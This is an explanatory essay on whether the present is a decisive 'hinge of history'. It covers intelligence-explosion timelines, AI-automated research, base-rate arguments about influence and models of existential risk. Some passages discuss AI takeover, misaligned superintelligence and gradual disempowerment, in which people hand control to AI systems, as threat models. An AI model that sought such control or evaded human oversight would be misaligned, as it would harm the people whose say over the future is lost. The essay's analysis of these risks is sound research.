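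MacAskill and Moorhouse define grand challenges as developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. This is a looser test than a large change in the probability of existential catastrophe, so not every grand challenge is a pivot point. For example, a bad law on asteroid mining could make one country far too rich but leave humanity's potential intact, whereas a takeover by AI or by a permanent dictatorship would destroy that potential. Their list is best read as a set of developments that might lead to a pivot point, and they admit that it leaves out technologies nobody has thought of.

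Some of these decisions could wait for better AI advisers, but others can be made only for a limited time. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China agreeing that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits. While neither knows who will win, both may prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them, but afterwards the winner has no reason to sign.

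People can also decide how fast AI develops. The leading country could build enough of a lead to slow down at the dangerous stage, or regulators could require safety tests before each release. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest making some algorithmic progress sooner, so that less is left to happen in a rush later. People who agree that a slower intelligence explosion would be safer can therefore disagree about whether to slow down AI research now.

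### How near it looked in late 2026

MacAskill and Moorhouse thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than not this century and might well begin within a decade. Part of their evidence was that the length of tasks AI systems can usually complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, systems would go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working month in a little over four years. A year later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which shortens this to about two and a half years. However, these tasks are mostly self-contained and give quick feedback, while a researcher also has to choose what to work on.

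AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the estimate. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. He guessed that the steep rise at the end came when staff gained access to a new model.

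Figures like these show that researchers use AI heavily, but they are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose that coding takes up half the time of a project and AI does 80% of the coding instantly. The project then takes 60% as long, so research is about 1.7 times as fast. An intelligence explosion also requires the faster research to produce AI that speeds up research further.

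In a July 2026 note published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), two researchers discuss *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they wrote with seven other economists. They found that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to fully autonomous growth, so they avoid it as a technical term and ask whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". They are least sure how much an increase in AI capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress. Shortages of data, computing power or experiments could each bring an acceleration to an end. They do not find the evidence for any of these shortages overwhelming, and they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They describe their own numerical estimates as very loose.

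*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which higher output funds more research. It finds that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite. Real growth cannot be infinite, so the result is best read as a sign of how little automation the model requires outside software. The six years assume that software research is fully automated, so the result does not give a date.

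By contrast, *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that friction will use up much of the gain from AI models helping to develop themselves. It predicts that models will still become central to their own development, with momentous and destabilising changes in the next few years. But as a company adds agents and computing power, more of the work is repetition, so progress would be closer to linear than exponential. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes sceptics including Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, who thinks "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way.

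Forecasters outside the companies tend to give later dates. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting events, expected it in 2047. The survey defined it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question assumed that such AI would arrive before 2100. In answer to a separate question, the experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it had arrived by then. They disagree with the companies mostly about when in this century it is likely to arrive.

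### Change without a single turning point

Even if powerful AI arrives in this century, it may not bring a pivot point. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and expect it to transform society over decades. A company can release a model in a day, but hospitals and courts need years to reorganise around it, and they have good reasons to be slow where mistakes kill people. On this view, people can notice and correct most failures before the next system spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient, and warn that trying to restrict AI to a few trusted organisations could concentrate power and make society more fragile.

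If they are right, important decisions about AI will be numerous and mostly reversible, and few will have much leverage. Their argument is strongest for hospitals and courts, and weaker for AI research, where the people who build the tools also use them and nobody needs a licence to try a new one. The OpenAI spending figures suggest that researchers there changed their habits within months. An intelligence explosion could take place inside a few companies while the rest of the economy was still procuring AI tools, although its results would have to spread beyond those companies before they transformed anything else.

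*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, businesses and cultures have served human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and audiences. As AI does more of the work, people might voluntarily hand over influence a little at a time, each time to a more competent system, until they have lost control, as MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise the idea. Competition would put anyone who refused at a disadvantage. This resembles Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability, with companies and ministries in place of motorists.

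Such a loss of control could be an existential catastrophe without a pivotal moment. If one company declines to replace its managers with AI, a rival that does so takes its customers, and the probability of catastrophe hardly changes. There might still be an earlier pivotal decision, such as whether AI systems may own property or whether governments tax automated work. That decision would probably look like a question of commercial law, and people looking for the day a machine becomes superintelligent would miss it.

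### Estimates of the risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. MacAskill reports that almost two-thirds of this came from misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, which Ord put at about one in ten. These estimates are one careful person's judgements, and there is no record of past existential catastrophes to check them against.

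In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group for estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and superforecasters gave their estimates, then spent months arguing in teams and revising them. The two groups still disagreed at the end, with the median expert giving a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. These figures are not directly comparable to Ord's, because they leave out permanent tyrannies and other catastrophes that people survive. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT came out, so its figures are a record of earlier opinion.

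These figures don't measure how much any decision could change the risk. An estimate of total risk already includes a guess about what people will decide, so it can be low even when a decision is pivotal. Suppose a government will choose between a safe design for some technology and one with a 20% chance of causing extinction, and forecasters are 95% confident it will choose the safe one. They should put the risk at 1%, the same as the median superforecaster's figure, even though the decision could change the probability of extinction by 20 percentage points.

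## The argument that we are unlikely to live at the decisive time

Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". He considered this period more dangerous and decisive than any other, and thought humanity would survive it if people acted wisely for a few hundred years. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he said it was fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings, in which case this might be the most critical period in the history of the universe. MacAskill points out that Parfit hardly argued for any of this in print. The EA Forum entry *hinge of history* lists Toby Ord and GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky among others who have held the view.

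MacAskill restated Parfit's remark as a claim that can be assigned a probability. In his version, we are among the very most influential people who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. He suggests reading "very most influential" as the top million. This claim is bolder than Parfit's because it concerns only people alive today, rather than everyone in the next few centuries. The difference matters for MacAskill's question of whether to spend or save, because a peak of influence two hundred years from now would be a reason to save. His version also includes the important assumption that humanity survives for a very long time.

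He has two arguments against the claim. The first is that people's knowledge has been growing and will probably keep growing, so later generations should be more influential. The second is about base rates and would apply even if knowledge did not grow.

### The base-rate argument

The argument starts from the self-sampling assumption, the rule that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers in their reference class. For example, Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing about her own sense of humour should put her chance of being among the hundred funniest at 100 in 5.4 million.

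MacAskill then estimates how many people are still to come. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, and with a billion people per century that makes 10^16 people. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, with as many people around each, there would be 10^24. The chance of being among the million most influential is then

10^6 ÷ 10^24 = 10^−18

which is about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only 10^14 people to come, the chance is 10^−8, or roughly that of winning a lottery.

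Evidence can raise a low probability. The Bayes factor measures how strong evidence is, by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Raising a probability from 10^−8 to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance has a factor of about 3, and statisticians conventionally call 100 "decisive". MacAskill thinks the case for a pivotal present rests on informal arguments that few outsiders have examined. He finds it hard to see why these arguments should count for more than one good trial, let alone three million times more.

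He estimated the factor another way in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* People living at the hinge of history would certainly see signs of it, but so might people who lived through the birth of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars. If one ordinary century in a hundred has such signs, seeing them gives a factor of 100. That would raise his starting probability, then 1 in 100,000, to 1 in 1,000. His final estimate for this century was between 0.1% and 1%, which he called "very made-up and very unstable". *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* includes the complaint that the later chapter doesn't really give numbers for his starting or final probability.

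### Why the belief looks fishy

People often overcome far lower starting probabilities. A shuffled pack can come out in about 10^68 orders, yet anyone who watches the cards being dealt can be sure which order she saw. MacAskill replies that the hinge of history claim is "fishy" as well as improbable. If the cards come out sorted by suit and rank, an observer should conclude that nobody shuffled the pack, whereas she has no such alternative explanation for a random-looking order.

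For the hinge of history, the alternative is that the person who believes in it has reasoned badly. MacAskill compares two products:

P(reasoning badly) × P(it seems to be the hinge, given bad reasoning)

P(reasoning well) × P(it seems to be the hinge, given good reasoning)

He thinks the first is much larger. The events of one's own time are more vivid than those of other times. As an example, he quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to destroy the feudal lords of China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". People who want the world to take extinction more seriously also have a motive to find the present dangerous.

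Li Si is a more complicated example than MacAskill suggests. The opportunity was real and its effects were large. Qin conquered the other states in 221 BC, and emperors ruled China for most of the next two thousand years. But Li Si could not have known how the opportunity ranked against everything else that would happen in 10,000 ages.

People have also made the opposite mistake of overlooking real turning points. A commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that Isaac Newton and the Roman poet Lucretius each explained away the inventions of their time as a sign that the world, or humanity, was young. MacAskill replied that this doesn't make the belief in a hinge any more likely to be true. He is right, since people who miss real turning points are no better at avoiding false ones.

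But the fishiness argument has little force without the low starting probability. Suppose people would always believe they lived at the hinge if they did, and would believe it 10% of the time if they didn't. The belief would then be true about once in ten million cases if the starting probability is 10^−8, but about a third of the time if it is 1 in 20.

The 2019 post also includes a stranger version of the argument, in which we may be living in a simulation of the hinge rather than at the hinge itself. Future people might simulate the most important period in history more often than any other, just as historians today study the industrial revolution more than fourth-century Indonesia. MacAskill was reluctant to give this much weight. The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the comments that the people in the original period might still have nearly all the influence, however often their descendants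 simulated them. If everyone who seems to live in that period reasons alike, they should choose the policy that works best for the originals.

### What happens if survival is uncertain

MacAskill's version of the argument assumes that humanity survives, and Mogensen objects to this assumption. Anyone who knew this version was true would know that humanity would last for ages, and would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction this century. The abstract of MacAskill's chapter quotes Parfit's opposite conclusion: "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history."

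Mogensen's repair is to say only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which someone can believe while thinking extinction quite likely. Let *N* be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions, and let *F* mean being among the million most influential of them. By the self-sampling assumption,

P(F, given N = n) = 1/n

Nobody knows *N*, so one has to average over its possible values, weighting each by its probability:

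P(F) = Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)

It is tempting to work out the expected population first and then divide one by it, which gives 1/E(N). The two can differ enormously. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If there are otherwise 10^24 people to come, then

E(1/N) ≈ 0.1 × 1/7,700 + 0.9 × 1/10^18 ≈ 1.3 × 10^−5

1/E(N) ≈ 1/(0.9 × 10^18) ≈ 1.1 × 10^−18

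The correct figure is thirteen orders of magnitude higher, and practically all of it comes from the possibility that humanity ends soon.

A probability of 1.3 × 10^−5 is still only about 1 in 77,000. It is low largely because it applies to a person rather than a century. Even if the present generation were certainly the last, a random member of it would have only a 1 in 7,700 chance of being in the top million. The same calculation for centuries gives much higher figures, as William Kiely showed in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* If civilisation ends this century, this is the most influential century left, so the probability that it is the most influential one left is at least the probability of extinction. With a 1% risk of extinction in each of the next thousand centuries, Kiely's method gives this century a 4.65% chance of being the most influential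 still to come.

MacAskill accepted that he had averaged wrongly, but replied that being the most influential person matters much less in a short history than in a long one. He therefore proposed looking only at futures with a large population, where the starting probability is as low as he had said.

That reply doesn't work for someone who has to make a decision. Kiely answered that people whose history turns out short may have had the power to make it long. If a government is choosing between a safe technology and one that might kill everybody, its choice partly determines whether humanity has a long future. Leaving out the short futures excludes the cases in which the government chose badly, and those cases make the decision important.

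MacAskill still has a point about people who believe in a time of perils. They usually think humanity has a good chance of surviving it and then lasting for a very long time, so they must think it fairly likely that they are both highly influential and near the start of a vast history. Mogensen's correction does not make that combination less surprising.

### The surprise of being early

Much of the surprise comes from being early, which accounts for thirteen of the eighteen orders of magnitude in MacAskill's figure. Being influential accounts for the other five. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If 10^24 people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 10^11 is 10^−13. Suppose that the million most influential people are all in this early group. Someone who knows from the date that she is in this group then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them.

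A commenter on the 2019 post listed the possible responses to finding ourselves so early: we may be very lucky; we may not be early, because the future is short or we are in a simulation; or early people may have no special influence. The Doomsday argument treats an early birth as evidence of a short future. MacAskill rejects this argument. He accepts the self-indication assumption, under which our existence favours theories with many observers, and this cancels the Doomsday argument. He therefore can't use the improbability of an early birth as an argument against a long future.

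Being early raises the chance of being influential only if influence is concentrated at the start. MacAskill considers one possible reason for this, that people can affect the future but not the past, and finds it too weak to matter. The first person ever born has only twice as many people after her as the person in the middle of history, and a factor of two is negligible compared with 10^18. A stronger case would require showing that early events can close off later ones.

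### Ord's alternative

Ord proposed a reason of this kind in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* Extinction can happen only once, and so can a permanent lock-in. The chance that such an event *first* happens in a given century must therefore fall over time, because it becomes more likely that one has already happened. Ord thought a uniform prior, which treats every century alike, was the wrong choice.

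To put a number on it, he used Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening in every period, and that this chance could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. After *n* periods without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a probability of 1 in 2,002 for this century. Ord prefers a variant, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1 and roughly halves the answer. He also thinks one should measure history in lives, not years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century counts as about a twentieth of history so far. This makes the probability about 5%, or 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior.

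| Claim and starting assumption | Starting probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the top million, with 10^24 people to come | 10^−18 | about 10^17 |
| Being in the top million, with 10^14 people to come | 10^−8 | about 10 million |
| Being in the top million, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last | 1.3 × 10^−5 | about 8,500 |
| Lock-in or extinction this century, by Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | about 220 |
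| Lock-in or extinction this century, by Laplace's rule, counting lives | about 1 in 20 | about 2 |

MacAskill had several objections to using Laplace's rule this way. If the first person born used it, she would give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow. The answer also changes with the starting date, which could be the origin of mammals or the start of the information age. If exactly three people will ever live, one of them must be the most influential, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but the rule gives 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12, or 3/4. The rule would also give the same probability to a lock-in of fascist values, of Kantian values, and of any values at all, which is inconsistent.

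Ord replied that he would use the rule where one event prevents later ones, but not for strength or any other superlative when the total population is known. He would adjust it for particular kinds of lock-in, according to how long each might be expected to take. He also thought a uniform prior proves too much, since it leaves almost no chance of extinction or lock-in next century, whatever the evidence.

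The worst problem for Ord's prior, which he conceded, is that Laplace's rule, counted in centuries, gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without the event. MacAskill suggested that such a long wait should make people favour much lower rates. That seems right, and it makes 5% look too high. But a uniform prior also fits history poorly. Another commenter observed that, under such a prior, humanity's first million years would have been very unlikely to include the invention of farming and a trip to the Moon.

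As MacAskill noticed, the two men were also discussing different claims, since Ord's prior is for an event and MacAskill's is for a person's rank. In the chapter, MacAskill dismissed Ord's proposal as a "red herring", partly because he thought "most influential" should work like "funniest" or "most beautiful". But a pivot point is much more like Ord's event than a ranking. Ord's more cautious conclusion was that the prior should fall over time at an unknown rate, so priors alone can't establish either his 5% or MacAskill's tiny figures. That conclusion holds despite all of MacAskill's objections.

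### The next thousand years

Greg Lewis, another commenter, argued that altruists need to compare the present only with times they could pass resources to. They can't send money to the past, and probably can't send it a million years ahead. MacAskill partly accepts Lewis's argument and states a narrower version of the claim, that we are among the very most influential people who will live in the next thousand years.

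He agrees that this is much more plausible, but thinks a similar argument applies. If 100 billion people live in that time, the chance of being in the top million is 1 in 100,000. His better point is that fast growth and life on a single planet favour the next few centuries about as much as this one. He also warns against being certain that nobody can send resources more than a thousand years ahead, because a fund that lasted that long might own a large part of the world.

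Over a thousand years, however, a uniform prior gives each of the ten centuries a 10% chance of being the most influential, and a Bayes factor of 9 would raise this century's chance to 50%. Informal arguments can't easily supply a factor of ten million, but they might supply a factor of 9 if they pointed to something expected in this century and not in the next.

### Being decisive without being the most decisive

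The base-rate argument produces tiny probabilities because it concerns the single most influential century. But any number of centuries could contain a decision that changes the probability of existential catastrophe by several percentage points. If one century in fifty does, the starting probability for a random century is 1 in 50, however long civilisation lasts.

A very long future does limit how common these decisions can be. Suppose that every century brings a choice between a safe option and one with a 3% chance of extinction, and that people choose the safe option 99% of the time. The risk is then 0.03% a century, and humanity lasts about 3,300 centuries on average. To last a billion years, or ten million centuries, people would have to face such choices far less often or make almost no mistakes. At the same error rate, humanity could expect to survive about a few thousand of these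 choices. Spread evenly over a billion years, they would occur in roughly one century in 3,000, compared with one in ten million for the most influential century. That share is still low, but Ord's point about events that rule out later ones is a reason to expect more of these choices near the beginning than even spacing implies.

MacAskill argues that it matters whether the present is the most influential time or merely an enormously influential one. If a later time will be more influential, altruists could do more good by saving their money to spend then. He also points out that some theories are compatible only with the stronger claim. If the first superintelligence will settle the whole future, as Bostrom thought it might, its arrival is the decisive moment in history, and anyone who finds that incredible has to doubt the theory too. The weaker claim is compatible with many less extreme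 dangers, such as a pathogen that one treaty could have kept out of most laboratories.

Someone can think this century is decisive and still deny that now is the best time to act. Shulman argued in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that early periods have a strong advantage, because populations are small and nobody has yet settled the future. But he thought it quite plausible that one more altruist could have done much more about long-run risks in 1960 than today, since hardly anybody was working on them then. MacAskill wrote in the post itself that it might still be right to devote significant resources to whatever would be best if this were the most influential time, whether the chance of that is 30% or 0.1%.

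## How the value of a pivot depends on what comes after it

Preventing extinction in this century achieves much less if humanity is likely to die out in the next. The leverage formula includes this in V, the value of the future if there is no catastrophe now, but it doesn't settle how large V is. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show how small V might be. He argues that high existential risk usually makes reducing it less valuable, whereas many people think that reducing it is astronomically valuable because the risk is very high, say 20% this century. He revised the argument in *High risk, low reward*.

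### If the risk never falls

Suppose that every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction, and that a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks as they were. They raise the chance of surviving this century by f × r. If humanity survives, it has the value of this century plus a future worth the same as before:

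v + v(1 − r) ÷ r = v ÷ r

The gain is therefore

(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, and even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it shortens the future they are saving in the same proportion. If they can remove one percentage point of risk rather than a given fraction, the work is less valuable when the risk is high. The gain is 0.5v when the risk is 2% and 0.05v when it is 20%.

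A tenth of v is still worth ten years of life for everyone on Earth. But under the model, the size of the future can't justify very small reductions in risk. With eight billion people, a century contains about 800 billion years of life, so cutting the risk by a trillionth of its current level is worth about ten months of one person's life. Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. He doesn't dispute safety work whose benefits to people alive today justify its cost.

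He tries several ways of making the gain larger. The value of a century might grow as population and welfare do. If the nth century is worth n times as much as this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth gains 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If it is worth n² times as much, the gain is 4.5v. If it is worth n³ times as much, which might describe people settling space in all directions at a steady speed, the gain is 60.5v. With exponential growth, the expected value at 20% risk becomes infinite once each century is worth 1.25 times the one before, which takes growth of only about 0.22% a year. Thorstad replies that no such growth can last forever, and MacAskill's calculation about the atoms in the galaxy supports him.

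People today might also reduce the risk in later centuries. But cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, in every century gains only five-ninths of v, while cutting it by nine-tenths, to 2%, gains 45v.

### If the danger passes

The answer changes completely in a time of perils. Let the risk be r for N centuries, including this one, and q in every century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains

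f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q) ÷ q

The part before the plus sign is the benefit while the danger lasts, which never exceeds f × v. The rest is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of a safe future.

If existential risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and 0.01% a century afterwards, the safe future is worth about 10,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, gains about 200v if the danger ends with this century. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the same cut gains only about 27v, because humanity has just a 13% chance of surviving the other nine. The table shows the gain from this cut.

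| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fall) | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to having a 20% chance of dying each day. Someone who faces that risk for a weekend, with a long and happy life to follow, should give up a lot to survive. But if the risk lasts a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and does better to enjoy the time she has.

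When risk is this high, a pivot has enormous value only if the time of perils is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Getting the later risk down to 0.01% would be hard. That is Ord's estimate of the risk from nature in the next century, so people would have to remove practically all the risk they create themselves.

However, the expected gain can be large even if this is unlikely to happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger ends with this century and risk then falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% for ever. The expected gain is about 20v, two hundred times the gain under constant risk. The safe future contributes more to this gain than the dangerous one unless its probability is below about 1 in 2,000. Thorstad concludes that the arguments for a fall in risk are inconclusive, but to show that the gain is small he would need to show that a fall is extremely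 unlikely.

### Space, wisdom and superintelligence

The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom writers usually credit with the idea of a time of perils, thought that every civilisation would have to settle space to survive. Parfit thought that humanity's descendants could spread through the galaxy if they needed to. Settlement would protect people from natural disasters, but these account for only about 0.01 of the 17 percentage points of risk that Ord estimates for the next century. MacAskill and Thorstad doubt that colonies on nearby planets would give much protection from a hostile superintelligence.

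Colonies around other stars would be safer, because a disaster might take years to reach them. But they are probably many millennia away, and at a risk of 20% a century, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting twenty centuries. Settling the stars might help to keep risk low once it has fallen, but it would come too late to end the present danger.

Ord calls the goal existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. He hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, even if individuals don't improve much. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad complains that neither Ord nor Sagan explains how growing wiser would cut risk so far, so soon. He uses unity as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's population united with all the others, its government would look after twenty times as many people. For India and China,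 which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad takes a twentyfold increase as the most that unity could bring in the importance governments give to existential risk, whereas a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is 2,000-fold. He also expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

The calculation about unity leaves out what could be unity's main benefit. In Bostrom's example of missile submarines that are easy to track, each superpower might attack because it fears the other. A single world government would have no rival to fear, so this danger would disappear however much weight officials gave to extinction. Unity would do less to stop five people from making a pathogen, unless it came with the policing Bostrom describes.

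A very long future also needs risk to keep falling. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk approaches zero fast enough for its sum over all centuries to stay finite. If risk is 20% this century and halves every century after that, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 65%. If risk is instead 20% divided by the number of the century (20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on), it still approaches zero, but a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

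Thorstad leaves out the possibility that superintelligence could end the danger. Bostrom suggested that it might bring civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage every other risk. Thorstad says in a footnote that the questions this raises are difficult to address in the space of a paper. That is reasonable, but it leaves a large gap in his case, because AI might end the danger within a century, and people who expect a pivot in this century are often thinking of this possibility. People can also build the first superintelligence only once. If it went well, the danger of building it would be over, even if people had not become any wiser.

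Such an agent would itself have to stay safe for thousands of centuries and use its abilities to reduce other risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by AI that doesn't reduce those risks. In one version, the rate of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth increases it by the same amount every year. In another, the rate rises towards a ceiling. Growth doesn't end the danger in either version.

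### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, proposed an economic reason for risk to fall. Some economists think that pollution rises as a poor country grows and falls once it is rich, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they are willing to give up more of it for safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety goods, and ε and β are positive constants:

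risk = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

In an early draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises fast enough as the economy grows and the returns to research diminish quickly. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, calls the formula a vast simplification and says it should change people's minds only a little.

Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but raises three objections. People who expect high existential risk mostly fear AI and engineered pathogens, which come from new technology rather than from consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can push one towards it. Ord thinks developing such a machine would be a bad idea. Finally, the model describes a society that divides its resources optimally, whereas each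 real country would like the others to pay for safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed the model so that technology causes the risk. A society with technology A can consume everything the technology makes possible, or consume a fraction x of it and give up the rest for safety:

risk = constant × A^α × x^β, where β is greater than α

With α = 1 and β = 2, a doubling of technology doubles the risk if people consume the whole gain, but halves it if they keep their consumption the same and spend the gain on safety. A planner who weighs consumption against survival spends nothing on safety at first, and then a growing share. She does this even if she cares little about the distant future, because her own generation also wants to live.

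The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. When it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1. At exactly 1, risk falls too slowly for that, as in the series that starts 20%, 10%, 6.7%. *The Economics of p(doom)* has a similar threshold, above which a planner tolerates very little extinction risk in return for growth, however fast.

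Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the case where γ is 1.5, a central estimate from the economics literature, and today's risk is about 0.1% a year. Risk starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has roughly a 65% chance of surviving for ever. In the long run, their formula gives a decline of only 0.4% a year, so risk takes about 170 years to halve. Even such a slow decline could make a pivot very valuable. If natural hazards added a further 0.01% risk a century, removing two percentage points of risk this century would gain at least 2% × 65% × 10,000v, or 130v.

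In a footnote, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. The model does answer his point about technology, but by requiring β to be greater than α, they assume that people can always buy safety faster than technology creates danger, which the asteroid example was meant to put in doubt. They defend the requirement by saying that otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, so the pace of growth would make no difference. That is a good reason to set the other case aside when deciding how fast to grow, but it isn't evidence that β is greater than α.

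The assumption of good policy is harder to defend. In a 2019 discussion of the early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter argued that fear of being conquered can lead countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the balance between speed and safety depends on market structure and institutions. Even a rich country that wants more safety may be unable to achieve it during an arms race.

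If risk depends only on how advanced technology is, faster progress makes survival more likely, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive. But when developing a technology is itself the danger, as in Bostrom's urn, the effect of speed is ambiguous. If each experiment carries its own risk, doing it sooner doesn't change that risk, which can be avoided only by never doing the experiment. Many pivot points would be of this kind, so a general case for growth is not a reason to build a particular machine that has a 3% chance of killing everyone.

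### Lock-in without a catastrophe

The leverage formula gives no weight to choices that make the whole future better or worse without changing the probability of existential catastrophe, but these choices may matter as much as those that do change it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Guive Assadi, 2026) makes this case against Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

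They divide the gain from an action into two parts. P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x stands for taking the action, and b for wasting the time or money instead:

gain = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, and the rest is its trajectory impact. Suppose small terrorist groups can make weapons that would kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. The government would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5% worse at every later date. If a future with neither extinction nor this government is worth 100, the government has an existential impact of +1 and a trajectory impact of −5. Someone following Maxipok would choose it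 despite the net loss of 4.

Bostrom's rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because then it would only matter which group we ended up in. He has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the ideal over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid arguments that could change his mind. Value might instead have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations come near. But suffering seems to have no similar limit, so futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are.

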